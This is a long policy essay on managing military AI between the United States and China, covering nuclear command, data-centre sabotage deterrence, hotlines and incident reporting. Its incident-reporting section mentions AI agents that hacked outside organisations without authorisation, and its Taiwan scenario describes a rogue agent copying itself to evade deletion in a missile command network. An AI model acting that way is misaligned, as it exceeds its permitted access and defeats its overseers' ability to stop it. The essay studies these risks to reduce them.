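A country that relies on forward defence would strike on much weaker evidence of an attack than one that relies on hardening, which would have to be almost certain. The opponent of a country that relies on forward defence can work this out, and will become more nervous too. The middle row shows that forward tools do much less harm when their owner can manage without them, so a military that wants to keep them could make them less alarming by spending more on hardening and spare links.

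Suppose that American and Chinese delegates try to agree on how AI-supported command would affect a crisis. The Americans know about their own hardening programmes and have read about Chinese counter-AI operations, so they put the American system in the top row and the Chinese one in the bottom row. The Chinese delegates have read about defending forward and do the reverse. Each delegation concludes that the technology is mildly destabilising when its own side uses it and severely destabilising when the other side does. They could agree on every fact about the software and still reach opposite conclusions, so they have to agree on their assumptions about defences before they can agree on effects.

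### Sorting tools by what they can do

One way to resolve the disagreement is to judge a tool by what it could do to the other side, which matters more than the domain it acts in. A radio link that backs up a severed cable crosses domains but threatens nobody. An intrusion that stops a cyberattack can cause alarm even if it never leaves cyberspace.

International law already leans this way. Corn and Jensen argue that whether corrupting another state's data counts as unlawful coercion depends mainly on the intended outcome, and less on the kind of data. Delegates can't observe intention, so they would need a slightly different test. They could ask what the worst effect of a tool would be if its owner used it fully, and in particular whether it could stop the other side from detecting a nuclear attack or retaliating after one. Malware in a missile command network could, even if it has only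 been used for surveillance so far, while jamming the drones within 20 kilometres of a ship could hardly do either.

This test would classify much ordinary espionage as dangerous. Intelligence agencies on both sides would object, with some reason, because some of that spying helps governments see that no attack is coming. The test also leaves hard cases, such as a jammer that normally protects an airfield but is powerful enough to reach a communications satellite. But it would separate the tools that both militaries could discuss calmly from the much smaller number that could set off a nuclear crisis.

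### Leaving nuclear command alone

Another option is a promise to keep cross-domain tools away from NC3. In Kim, writers from both countries support some version of this. Lyu wants the two governments to discuss a commitment not to intrude into core NC3 systems, and Segal suggests public statements of self-restraint. Jiang would extend the commitment to AI systems within NC3 and have it cover data poisoning as well as cyberattacks.

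Such a promise would require the United States to give up left-of-launch operations against China's nuclear missiles, though it could keep them for North Korea. China would have to stop treating American warning satellites as targets in a conventional war. This looks like a fair exchange because each country would give up the tool that most threatens the other's confidence in its deterrent.

In practice, it is hard to determine what counts as NC3. Jiang acknowledges that its parts may be widely scattered and include civilian and dual-use systems. Giving the other side a complete list of what to avoid would also give it a list of targets. MacDonald's proposal for satellites may be a partial answer. He wants the United States to put its regional missile sensors and nuclear warning sensors on separate, easily distinguishable satellites at different altitudes, so that China could not attack the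 nuclear ones by mistake. He also suggests keep-out zones around high-value satellites. Separating systems this way is expensive, and it is harder in computer networks, where one server may handle both nuclear and conventional messages.

Nobody has a convincing way to verify the promise either, and the history of the 2015 agreement is discouraging, but the promise could still do some good. At present, a Chinese officer who finds American code in a nuclear network might interpret it as routine spying or as preparation for war. After a promise, the code would at least be a clear violation that the two governments could raise with each other, and an American operator who wanted to place it would need authorisation to break the promise. Lyu proposes a weaker rule that might be easier to accept, under which only senior leaders could approve cyber operations against nuclear systems. This would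 not rule out a deliberate attack, but it should reduce the number of intrusions that a president doesn't know about.

Even a perfect promise would cover only nuclear command. It would not settle how the two militaries defend the AI in their air defences, ships and conventional headquarters, where a war over Taiwan would begin.

### One assessment with two branches

For everything outside NC3, the delegates could record their disagreement in the assessment. For example, they could write that an AI-supported command system adds little pressure to strike first if its owner relies on hardening and spare capacity, but a great deal if its owner relies on disabling the other side's networks, satellites or launchers. Both delegations could sign that sentence because it leaves open which description fits which country.

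Each side would probably claim that its own defences are the less escalatory kind. That would still be an improvement, because they would be arguing about defences, on which there is some evidence. Delegates could ask how much each military spends on spare links, or whether its units practise with their satellites and networks switched off. A military that regularly trains without its AI has less need to strike first to protect it, and it could show these exercises to the other side without revealing how the software works. The evidence would never be complete, because the most important forward tools are secret.

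Both governments also have a reason to dislike the more alarming branch. If they signed it, Washington would be accepting that tools it calls defensive can encourage a first strike, and Beijing would have to discuss Chinese counter-AI operations that the white paper leaves out. The wording would have to apply equally to both, and it might be easier to get a first draft from retired officers than from serving ones.

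## Threats against the data centres that train and run AI

Much of the AI that armed forces use runs in data centres, large buildings full of servers that any imaging satellite can find. An attacker who destroys one can shut down the software it runs and delay the models its owner is training. Some American writers think that if the United States and China each threatened to cause such delays by sabotaging the other's data centres, they could deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every strategically important field.

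### The argument for sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made this case in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI company Scale. They called the arrangement *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their argument as three premises. It assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

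The first premise is that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The second is that China would sabotage American AI development to prevent this, and the third is that the United States would then back down instead of risking a world war. If American leaders can foresee this, they have little reason to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors also think avoiding a race would be good, because the two countries could then develop AI slowly and more safely.

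Slow development would need a way to check that neither side was cheating. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the 2025 paper, suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand transparency. For example, an AI system might inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complied with the agreed limits, keeping the rival's other secrets hidden.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is loose. A nuclear threat succeeds if nobody ever carries it out, and its trigger is obvious. A saboteur has to estimate how close the rival's project is to success, act before it gets there, and possibly act again when the rival rebuilds.

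### Delaney's objections

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives reasons for and against each premise. China might fear American superintelligence because AI that automates AI research could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. It might also fear that the Americans would lose control of the system, which would be no better for Beijing. But even superintelligence would struggle to disable a whole nuclear arsenal, because command systems can be cut off from outside networks and an attack that missed a few dozen warheads would still invite retaliation. James Fearon, in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), also doubts that advanced AI would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that China could probably stay competitive by stealing an American model.

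However, the premise is about what Chinese leaders believe, and they could be afraid even if Fearon is right, or not afraid when they should be. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. He gives the first premise a probability of about 70 percent.

For the second premise, Delaney lists possible attacks from least to most severe: cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut cables, then assassinations of researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons. He counts the premise as true only if the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. China might hold back because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up. It would also struggle to say when it would attack, because no single event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable.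 The United States could add a few more chips every month without giving Beijing an obvious moment to act. Delaney replies that a vague threat can still deter, and that China could start with small attacks to show where its limits are. He gives the premise about a 60 percent chance of being true.

The United States might back down because its voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, especially if China offered to slow its own AI programme too. But Washington might think Beijing was bluffing, since many of China's past "final warnings" led to little action. The United States might also move training underground or spread it across many sites. Delaney puts the chance that it would back down at 60 percent.

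Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows American AI by six months or more. These figures are one researcher's judgements. Lowering each by ten percentage points would give 15 percent, and raising each by ten would give 39 percent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* is more negative, concluding that the scheme as proposed is unlikely to be effective or stable.

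The fear behind the first premise could also lead to war rather than deterrence. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves or deny them to a rival. A leader who expects sabotage also has a reason to attack the saboteur first.

### How much time would strikes buy?

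In one quantitative model, physical attacks on AI hardware delay a country's ability to train a superintelligent system by roughly one to five years. The model starts with a forecast of each country's computing power and sets the amount needed to train such a system. It then removes some of the hardware and calculates how much later the country would reach that amount. The model also includes software improvements, which let the same chips do more, and assumes that their pace depends on the computing power available for research.

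The analysis depends heavily on the assumptions that most chips stay concentrated in a few very large sites, that China has about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power by the time of the strike, and that the country under attack keeps building at its planned rate. The last assumption may not hold, because private investors might not want to pay for buildings that an enemy had just shown it could destroy.

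In the model, destroying even 90 percent of existing chips delays development only a little, because each year's new chips outnumber those of the year before. Attacking the factories that make advanced chips, most importantly TSMC's in Taiwan, delays development much more, but only if it happens early. By the time a government has good evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs. A combined attack on data centres and factories stays effective for longer, and the most aggressive version destroys new chips every month. Any of these attacks, if made in the last year before superintelligence, delays it by at most three years.

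A government could also respond by nationalising the surviving chips. Under the model's assumptions, it would give 90 percent of them, and of all later chips, to the leading developer solely for research. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. A country has 100 units of computing power and will add another 100 over the next year. Its leading developer has 30 percent of the total. An attacker destroys 90 units but leaves the chip factories alone.

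| Units held by the leading developer | Just after the strike | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| No strike | 30 | 60 |
| Strike, chips stay with their owners | 3 | 33 |
| Strike, government gives the developer 90% of all chips | 9 | 99 |

After a year, the developer has about two-thirds more computing power than it would have had in peace. To make this possible, other companies and their customers lose nearly all of theirs. If the attacker had also destroyed the factories, no new chips would arrive and the developer would still have only nine units. The government could have nationalised the chips without being attacked, but a strike would make it much easier to persuade the public to accept this. A blockade of Taiwan could have the same effect.

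China would find a campaign against the other's data centres much harder than the United States would. It would have to hit several dozen targets across a continent it can barely reach with conventional weapons, and it depends partly on the same foreign chip factories that supply the United States. The surviving projects would probably move into hardened military sites, so each government would know less about the other's progress than before the attack.

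### What CNAS recommended

The American debate also covers the opposite case, in which China pulls ahead and the United States intervenes. Jacob Stokes examined it in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, published on 27 August 2026, four weeks before Xi met Trump in Washington. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.

The report makes nine recommendations, none of which is to strike a data centre. The one that attracted attention is for Washington to run a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A third is to create diplomatic channels with allies and with China, and to put AGI on their agenda.

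Some accounts of the report are much more dramatic. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, presents an exercise as a proposal. Futurism quotes Stokes as writing that conventional munitions could destroy data centres, but also that bombing them would cross a major threshold in US-China relations. Neither statement is in the executive summary. These accounts have some basis, because Stokes treats preventive strikes as an option for the government to study. At an online event in early September, he said American agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

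Beijing does not appear to have responded officially. William Hartung, an American at the Project on Government Oversight, published one of the sharpest criticisms, warning that strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. The closest official Chinese position is in the 2025 white paper, which promises "all necessary measures" against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure but does not specify how China would respond to a missile strike. Critical infrastructure presumably includes large data centres.

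A Chinese official would have good reason to find the discussion alarming. CNAS itself thinks that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities, but that it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's. The United States could therefore threaten China over a project that China is not pursuing in the form Americans imagine. Stokes does not speak for the US government, but few Chinese readers will rule out that the Pentagon has already held the exercise he recommends.

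### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, just after the American and Israeli attack on Iran began, Iran struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed drones, according to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026). Iran also hit a third commercial data centre, in Bahrain, which Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, say belonged to Amazon too.

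Vogt and Kollars report that the strikes disrupted digital services for banks, payment platforms and other customers. A month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared that 18 large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, were legitimate military targets. In *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, Balents (2026) calls the March strikes the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history.

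Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf are poor evidence for the sabotage argument. Iran wanted to punish American companies and the Gulf states that host them, and there is no sign that it was trying to delay the development of an AI model. It was also already under heavy bombardment, so it had less to lose from escalation than China would in peacetime. The data centres it attacked were in small countries without nuclear weapons. Most of the data centres that matter to the United States and China are on their own territory, where only a very aggressive opponent would attack them.

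The strikes show that a cheap drone can interrupt services for people with no part in a war, and that an attacker will name private companies as military targets. Sabotage could be cheaper still. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report's claim that a $20,000 attack could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The report redacts the method, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

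### One building, three uses

Suppose a data centre in Virginia stores hospital records, runs software that ranks targets for a Pacific headquarters, and trains a new AI model. During a war over Taiwan, Chinese officers attack it to stop the targeting. They consider this an ordinary counter-AI operation, but Americans see an attack on their homeland that has closed hospitals, and some suspect its real purpose was to help China win the AI race.

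The mixture is likely to become more common. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) says that government and defence bodies are rapidly adopting AI systems that act without human oversight or provide the main basis for federal decisions, and it therefore calls uninterrupted computing a national security priority. Balents notes that the Pentagon's January AI strategy treats computing power as a resource for fighting wars, and that northern Virginia has more than 300 data centres a short drive from the Pentagon.

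American and Chinese delegates would first have to agree on when a data centre counts as a strategic target. Under the narrow definition of strategic stability, it would count if losing it made its owner less able to detect a nuclear attack or to retaliate, which would exclude a site that only trains chatbots. But a government that accepts the first premise of the sabotage argument would say that it could lose its independence within a few years if it lost that site. The delegates could record these as two separate reasons for calling a site strategic, because the first depends on what the site does now and the second on a contested forecast.

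The United States and China would also disagree about defences. Short-range weapons that shoot down drones over a data centre do not threaten anyone in China, but a shield against long-range missiles would meet the same Chinese objections as Golden Dome. The programme's stated priorities do not yet include data centres, but Balents thinks applying its approach to them is the logical next step.

Under the sabotage argument, deterrence works only if both sides' data centres stay vulnerable, so a country that hardens its own against physical attack or cyberattack can race more safely. Delaney says that people who favour mutual sabotage might therefore want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and might not want the strongest possible cybersecurity. RAND's "AGI Rideout" strategy instead calls for a more resilient AI industry and better ways to counter AI-enabled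 weapons, and does not try to win or slow the race. A Chinese observer who saw the United States hardening its data centres could not tell whether it was preparing to ride out a dangerous period or to race through it.

The threat of retaliation can be read in the same two ways. Washington sees a promise to punish any attack on an American data centre as protecting property and lives, while a Chinese strategist who fears American superintelligence sees it as removing China's only way to stop that superintelligence.

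The victim of an attack might also respond in another domain. If Chinese malware ruined a training run in Texas, the United States might cut power to a Chinese data centre, sanction a bank or take no public action. The domain of a response would be a poor guide to whether it was proportionate, since malware and a bomb can cause the same six-month delay, but only the bomb is likely to kill workers. Missiles would be the most dangerous choice. China's known missiles with the range to hit Texas are nuclear, so American officers who saw one approaching would have to assume it carried a nuclear warhead.

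### Immunity, ambiguity or red lines

The two governments could declare data centres immune from attack, leave their intentions vague, or state which attacks they would answer with force. The table applies each policy to three hypothetical events.

| Event | Declared immunity | Deliberate ambiguity | Stated red lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware ruins a training run in peacetime | A violation, if the victim can prove who did it | The victim can respond quietly or not at all | The victim must respond if the line covers malware |
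| A missile hits a data centre that runs wartime targeting | A violation, though the attacker will say the building had lost its protection | Each side guesses how far the other will go | Both knew the likely response beforehand |
| A data centre burns down during a crisis and nobody knows why | The promise gives some reason to suspect an accident | Suspicion falls on the rival | Pressure to enforce the line before the facts are known |

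India and Pakistan set a partial precedent for immunity in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of these sites every January. A similar promise about data centres would be most useful in peacetime, when neither government has much to gain from an attack. In a war, it would protect whatever the owner put inside, so both militaries would be tempted to move their command software into protected buildings. To prevent this, they would have to separate military from civilian work, which could raise prices because companies sell computing power cheaply partly by mixing customers on the same machines. Supporters of the sabotage argument would also object that immunity lets the country ahead in AI extend its lead without interference.

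Ambiguity is the easiest policy, since it requires no agreement and is roughly what exists now. Delaney compares it to the way NATO countries treat Russian aircraft. Russia does not know exactly what would get a jet shot down, but the possibility still makes it more careful. The comparison is weaker for AI, because radar shows a jet's position, while a government has to infer a rival's progress towards superintelligence from chips, electricity and stolen documents. In the same RAND volume as Fearon, Sarah Kreps warns that ambiguity is dangerous in the period before AGI. A government that misjudges both its rival's progress and its rival's tolerance could start a conflict that neither side wanted.

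Red lines reduce the second kind of misjudgement, but they are most useful when governments can see whether they have been crossed. A red line set at a level of AI capability, such as AI that improves itself, is nearly useless because AI would reach that level gradually and outsiders would mostly be unable to see it happen. Actions are easier to observe, so each government could say, for instance, that it would treat a missile or drone strike on a data centre in its territory as an attack on the country. However, a rival may then assume that anything short of such a strike is permitted, and a leader who has promised to respond may feel bound to do so after an unexplained fire at a data centre.

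The best combination is probably a red line against physical attacks in peacetime and ambiguity about cyber intrusions, because neither country would give up such intrusions or could easily prove them. The delegates could not honestly promise much about wartime, but they could record a forecast that a strike on a data centre in either homeland would probably bring retaliation, perhaps against a different kind of target. The forecast could add that the victim might not believe the attacker's account of what it was aiming at.

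The two countries need a procedure for handling unexplained failures more than they need a policy on them. If AI agents from one country broke into a data centre in the other without orders, as agents did at Hugging Face in July, the victim could easily mistake the accident for sabotage. The incident channel that Washington says it has agreed with Beijing would suit this case well if the officials answering it could quickly reach both the company and the military.

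## Recording the understanding and testing whether it holds

By this stage the delegates would have a list of forecasts, calculations about surviving launchers, several ways AI could lead to a misjudgement, and an agreed two-branch sentence about defences. An officer who has to interpret a dead radio link could not use any of this. The delegates would still have to combine their assessments into one short document, then test whether people who have read it predict the other side better than people who haven't.

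### From threat assessments to a written record

Each delegation would first write down what it fears about particular systems on the other side. Chinese delegates might write two pages on Maven, the American targeting system, covering what they think it can find, which Chinese forces it endangers, and how China would react to signs of its use in a crisis. The Americans might do the same for Chinese software meant to control more than 80 aircraft at once. Naming systems helps at the start because planners worry about particular ones, but the final document can refer to classes of application instead. Neither side needs secret intelligence for a first draft. SIPRI (2026) compared AI in and around the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States using official documents and technical, media and industry reports, which it considers crucial where governments have been unclear.

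The owner of each system would then correct the draft. This step could easily leak secrets. If the Americans objected only to sentences that overrated Maven, the Chinese could assume that the rest were accurate. To avoid this, the two sides can agree beforehand to limit owners' comments to topics such as a system's purpose, who has to approve its output and whether nuclear forces use it. If owners never comment on accuracy or range, their silence about them reveals nothing. Owners may also lie, so a correction should come with something the other side can check, such as a published regulation or an exercise that satellites can observe. Otherwise the document would record the correction only as the owner's claim.

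Next, the delegates write down the causal claims they agree on and the disputes they cannot settle. The entries in this table are invented.

| Entry | Status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| If AI tracking improves, China will probably build more mobile launchers | Agreed | Tracking improves for several years and China's force stays level |
| American software can already follow most of those launchers for a day | Disputed (fact) | Evidence of how often the sensors look |
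| Washington wants the software for a first strike | Disputed (motive) | Probably nothing that either side could show |
| AI-supported command adds pressure to strike first if its owner relies on disabling the other side's forces | Agreed, with its condition | Evidence that units can fight without their AI |

Separating disputes about facts from disputes about motives saves time, because further meetings might settle the disputes about facts but not those about motives. The document also needs Chinese and English texts of equal standing. A translator who has not seen the original could translate each version back into the other language to catch words, such as "target", whose meaning changed in translation.

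The delegates would then run a crisis scenario together and correct any errors they found in the document. They would revise it regularly, perhaps every six months, and also within a month of any war, accident or public test that bears on an entry. If the Iran war had begun the day after the delegates signed, several entries on targeting software would have been out of date within a week.

### What to discuss first

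The delegates can't examine every application at once. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, by the Brookings scholar Sisson, proposes that the two countries first agree on a method for deciding which to examine first. Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can begin with a technical failure, such as an error in a model or a signal distorted by nature. It can also begin when a government disrupts or destroys something, on purpose or by accident. If the injured country responds with its own AI systems, those can also fail or provoke, and the cycle starts again.

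Sisson suggests ranking the dangers by risk (the probability of a crisis multiplied by its seriousness), by the number of scenarios people can foresee, or by the time until a system is ready for use. The invented figures below show how much the choice matters.

| Application | Chance of a crisis in a year | Seriousness | Risk | Foreseeable scenarios | Years until use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning software | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
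| Cyber agents | 2% | 200 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Uncrewed patrol boats | 10% | 20 | 2 | 12 | 1 |

Cyber agents rank first by risk and readiness, while patrol boats rank first by number of scenarios. If the chance of early-warning software causing a crisis were 0.5 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the software's risk would be 5 and it would rank first by risk. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, and Sisson says there is no widely accepted way to estimate them. She concludes that all three methods are imperfect but that this doesn't excuse inaction.

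Sun Chenghao, replying in the same collection, finds readiness the most practical criterion but warns that an immature technology could suddenly come into use. He would start with systems close to deployment and keep watching the rest. This seems sensible, except for early warning. An account meant to protect strategic stability should cover early warning from the start, even if the software is far from deployment, because a single error there could lead to nuclear war.

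Sisson's model also leaves out a danger that matters a great deal to China. Her crises begin when something fails or when a government disrupts or destroys something. But software that tracks missile launchers can lead Beijing to decide in peacetime that it needs more missiles, even if the software works perfectly and damages nothing. The delegates would have to add such slow effects to her list.

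### Does trust have to come first?

Xiao (2025), deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that co-hosts the dialogue, praises Sisson's method but thinks the obstacle is political. She describes US-China competition in AI as a *security dilemma*, the political scientist John Herz's term for a situation where each state's efforts to protect itself make the others less secure. China, she writes, sees American export controls as attempts to contain its development. She calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward", and suggests that each side define the areas where it cannot cooperate and stop expanding them.

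Two rivals don't need to trust each other to agree that a damaged warning satellite would alarm Washington. Xiao's argument implies that the procedure above starts in the wrong place, but her own first step is a technical discussion of the kind Sisson proposes. By September 2026 her emphasis had moved to practical cooperation alongside competition, which she argued for in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Trust matters more for what each side does with the finished document, because a government that expects to be cheated may accept every sentence in it and still prepare for the worst.

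Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief who also replied to Sisson, argues that outsiders can rarely tell a drone that runs AI from one that doesn't, or a military cyber tool from a civilian one, and that enough transparency to tell them apart could expose weaknesses. He therefore looks for "no-regrets" steps. The two sides could classify types of failure together, notify each other of exercises that involve AI, and exchange their principles for testing military AI without exchanging code. These steps would all supply evidence for the written record.

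### Hotlines and other confidence-building measures

Some proposals would help the two governments talk during an incident, when nobody has time to read a long assessment. Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that they should judge the AI dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, since neither restrains innovation, shifts the balance of power or includes any verification. CNAS (2021) made an early case for such measures in military AI, on the grounds that every country has an interest in preventing accidental war.

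Lonergan's precedents in War on the Rocks show that a channel can outlive its original purpose. The American-Soviet hotline of 1963 led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987, which Washington and Moscow extended to cyber crises in 2013. On 31 October 2016, Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. Lonergan acknowledges that governments can easily abandon voluntary measures. Russia did so in 2023, when it stopped sharing information about its forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. She also notes that negotiating a measure can become an end in itself. But when a state departs from behaviour that both sides have come to expect, its rival still gets a warning.

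The proposals that Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang published in September 2026 are closer to rules. Besides the limits on cyberattacks against nuclear command, Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled attacks on strategically important infrastructure, and Jiang would protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents, because automated defences on both sides could react to each other faster than people can intervene. Either government could use it to tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. According to AsiaOne, neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

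A hotline is useful only if somebody answers it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom the news site also cites, notes that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Americans until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. A new hotline will not change that, but Beijing could authorise a duty officer in advance to give a few fixed replies, such as "we have received your message" or "we are investigating". Agreeing on those replies in peacetime may help more than the hotline itself.

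### A standing dialogue, and who has to attend

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body that would define AI incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers from both countries discuss safety at sea. They infer from past dialogues that such talks survive when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow, and both sides benefit from attending.

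The maritime agreement is a mixed precedent. Beijing cancelled the meetings held under it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. A dialogue modelled on the agreement could also be suspended during a crisis, when the two countries most need it. Its notification procedures should therefore not depend on meetings, so that duty officers can still exchange messages when the meetings stop.

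Other formats would involve different participants. *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, which the newsletter writer Bill Bishop drafted with an AI model called Astra, would have Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead quarterly meetings, preferably in Switzerland. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favors frequent contact between technical experts in government agencies, who would exchange information and research without bargaining over concessions.

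| Format | Who attends | Who is probably missing | Why secrets are fairly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks led by economic officials | Treasury, trade and science officials | Officers and NC3 specialists | They know few military secrets |
| Government technical exchange | AI specialists from agencies | Commanders | Agencies clear their papers beforehand |
| Military talks | Serving officers | AI engineers | Officers keep to approved texts |
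| Track 2 | Scholars and retired officials | Anyone who can commit a government | Most of what they know is public or old |
| Standing incident dialogue | Officials, technical experts and companies, in subgroups | NC3 specialists, unless the governments add them | Each subgroup sees only its own subject |

The standing dialogue is the best fit because its subgroups can bring in soldiers and engineers without showing either group everything. It needs both because engineers can explain why a classifier fails but might not know what a commander does with its output, while commanders know how they use the output but might not know why the classifier fails. NC3 specialists are the hardest to recruit, since their work is among the most secret in either country. Retired warning officers could take their place at first.

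The two bureaucracies are also poorly matched. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI along with nuclear weapons and missiles. Washington divides the subject among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. With the Treasury leading the US side, a Chinese arms control diplomat may have no obvious counterpart in the talks.

### When to report an incident

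An incident channel needs a reporting threshold low enough to catch serious incidents but high enough that duty officers aren't overwhelmed with reports. Suppose AI agents from one country break into the other country's systems without authorisation 200 times a year, and two of these intrusions reach military networks. If the governments telephone about every case, the officers take about four calls a week and learn to ignore them. If they telephone only about the two, they have to recognise immediately which intrusions reached military networks.

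The cases of July 2026 suggest that it often won't. That month, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. OpenAI says its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed break-ins at three organisations during evaluations dating back to April.

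A rule requiring a government to call once it knew its country's agent was responsible would have produced a call a week late in the first case and perhaps three months late in the second. A better rule would let the victim call first and ask, and would require the other government to check with its companies and military units within a set number of hours. It would also cover suspected incidents. Each government would need its own rule requiring companies to report to it quickly, so that it has the information to pass on.

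Two levels of notification would keep the number of calls down. Unauthorised AI activity would prompt an urgent call if it might have touched nuclear command, military command or the systems that keep hospitals and power stations running. Everything else would go into a monthly list. For example, an AI agent that copied data from a Chinese retailer without authorisation would go on the list, but the same agent in the network of a Chinese missile base would prompt an urgent call.

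### A command network fails near Taiwan

In *Will China and the United States Pursue Strategic Stability?*, Swaine (2026) sees a rising possibility of a severe crisis over Taiwan, although he thinks near-term war remains very unlikely. On the third day of a hypothetical crisis of this kind, Chinese ships have surrounded the island for an exercise, and two American carriers are approaching. At two in the morning, messages begin to arrive late or twice on a Chinese missile command's network, which serves DF-26 units, some with nuclear warheads. Technicians find an AI agent that copies itself to another server whenever they delete it.

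The agent came in through a rented server in a third country, and its code resembles the output of a commercial American model. The resemblance is weak evidence of the agent's origin, because criminals can rent the same model and Chinese developers have trained their own systems on its outputs. The agent could have escaped from a Chinese contractor's test, US Cyber Command might have sent it, or an American company might have lost control of it. The US government doesn't know either, and has to question its own agencies and half a dozen companies.

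The table assumes that the two governments have already adopted the main proposals described above.

| Hours after the first fault | Event | Agreement that helps | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chinese officers ask whether nuclear orders still get through | A promise to stay out of NC3 makes an ordered American attack less likely | Nobody settled whether a mixed network counts as NC3 |
| 2 | Chinese software automatically attacks the rented server | The rule that humans must start attacks on vital systems | The server isn't a vital system, and belongs to a third country |
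| 3 | Washington calls to say that it is investigating | The incident channel, with a code that proves the call is genuine | Beijing may not reply for days |
| 5 | Chinese missile units leave their bases | A recorded forecast that China would disperse its missiles after such a fault | Some Americans will still see preparations to fire |
| 8 | The agent stops | An agreed joint review | Nobody knows whether it will return |

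The code in the third row, one of Kahl's suggestions, guards against AI that imitates a voice or forges a message. The forecast in the fourth row comes from the written record and may be the most useful item in the table. Without it, American officers would react before learning why the launchers had moved.

The call proves little, because a guilty government would make it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese leaders begin with a 30 percent belief that Washington ordered the attack. They think a guilty Washington would deny it 95 percent of the time and an innocent one always would. A denial then lowers their belief only to 29 percent (0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.70)). Now suppose that Washington also hands over an American company's logs, which show the agent escaping from a test. If a guilty government could produce convincing logs 5 percent of the time and an innocent one 20 percent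 of the time, the belief falls to about 10 percent. The figure for an innocent government is only 20 percent because it would have no logs to give if the agent was never American. In this example, access to company records lowers Chinese suspicion far more than a denial by telephone does.

American officials may also be unable to give a full denial. If Cyber Command had placed an unrelated surveillance program in the same network, they could truthfully say that the agent wasn't theirs. But a joint investigation might uncover the other program, so they would have a reason to limit it, and Chinese officers would notice. The 2024 principle doesn't help either, since humans already make every important decision in the scenario.

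### Tests of success

A good test of a shared understanding is whether each side can predict the other's reaction. War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* describes a crisis simulation from the 2010s in which American and Chinese participants played out a dispute between China and the Philippines. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the disputed area to reassure Beijing. This deeply alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now well placed to launch attacks and harder to hit.

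Before each move in a joint scenario, each team could privately write down how it expects the other to respond and the probability it gives that response. If an American team gives an 80 percent chance that China will welcome a carrier's withdrawal, and China does not, the team scores 0.64 under the squared-error rule for forecasts, where lower is better. A team that gave 30 percent scores 0.09, and one that always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. One move proves little, but a team whose average over thirty or forty moves is no lower than 0.25 does not understand its opponent.

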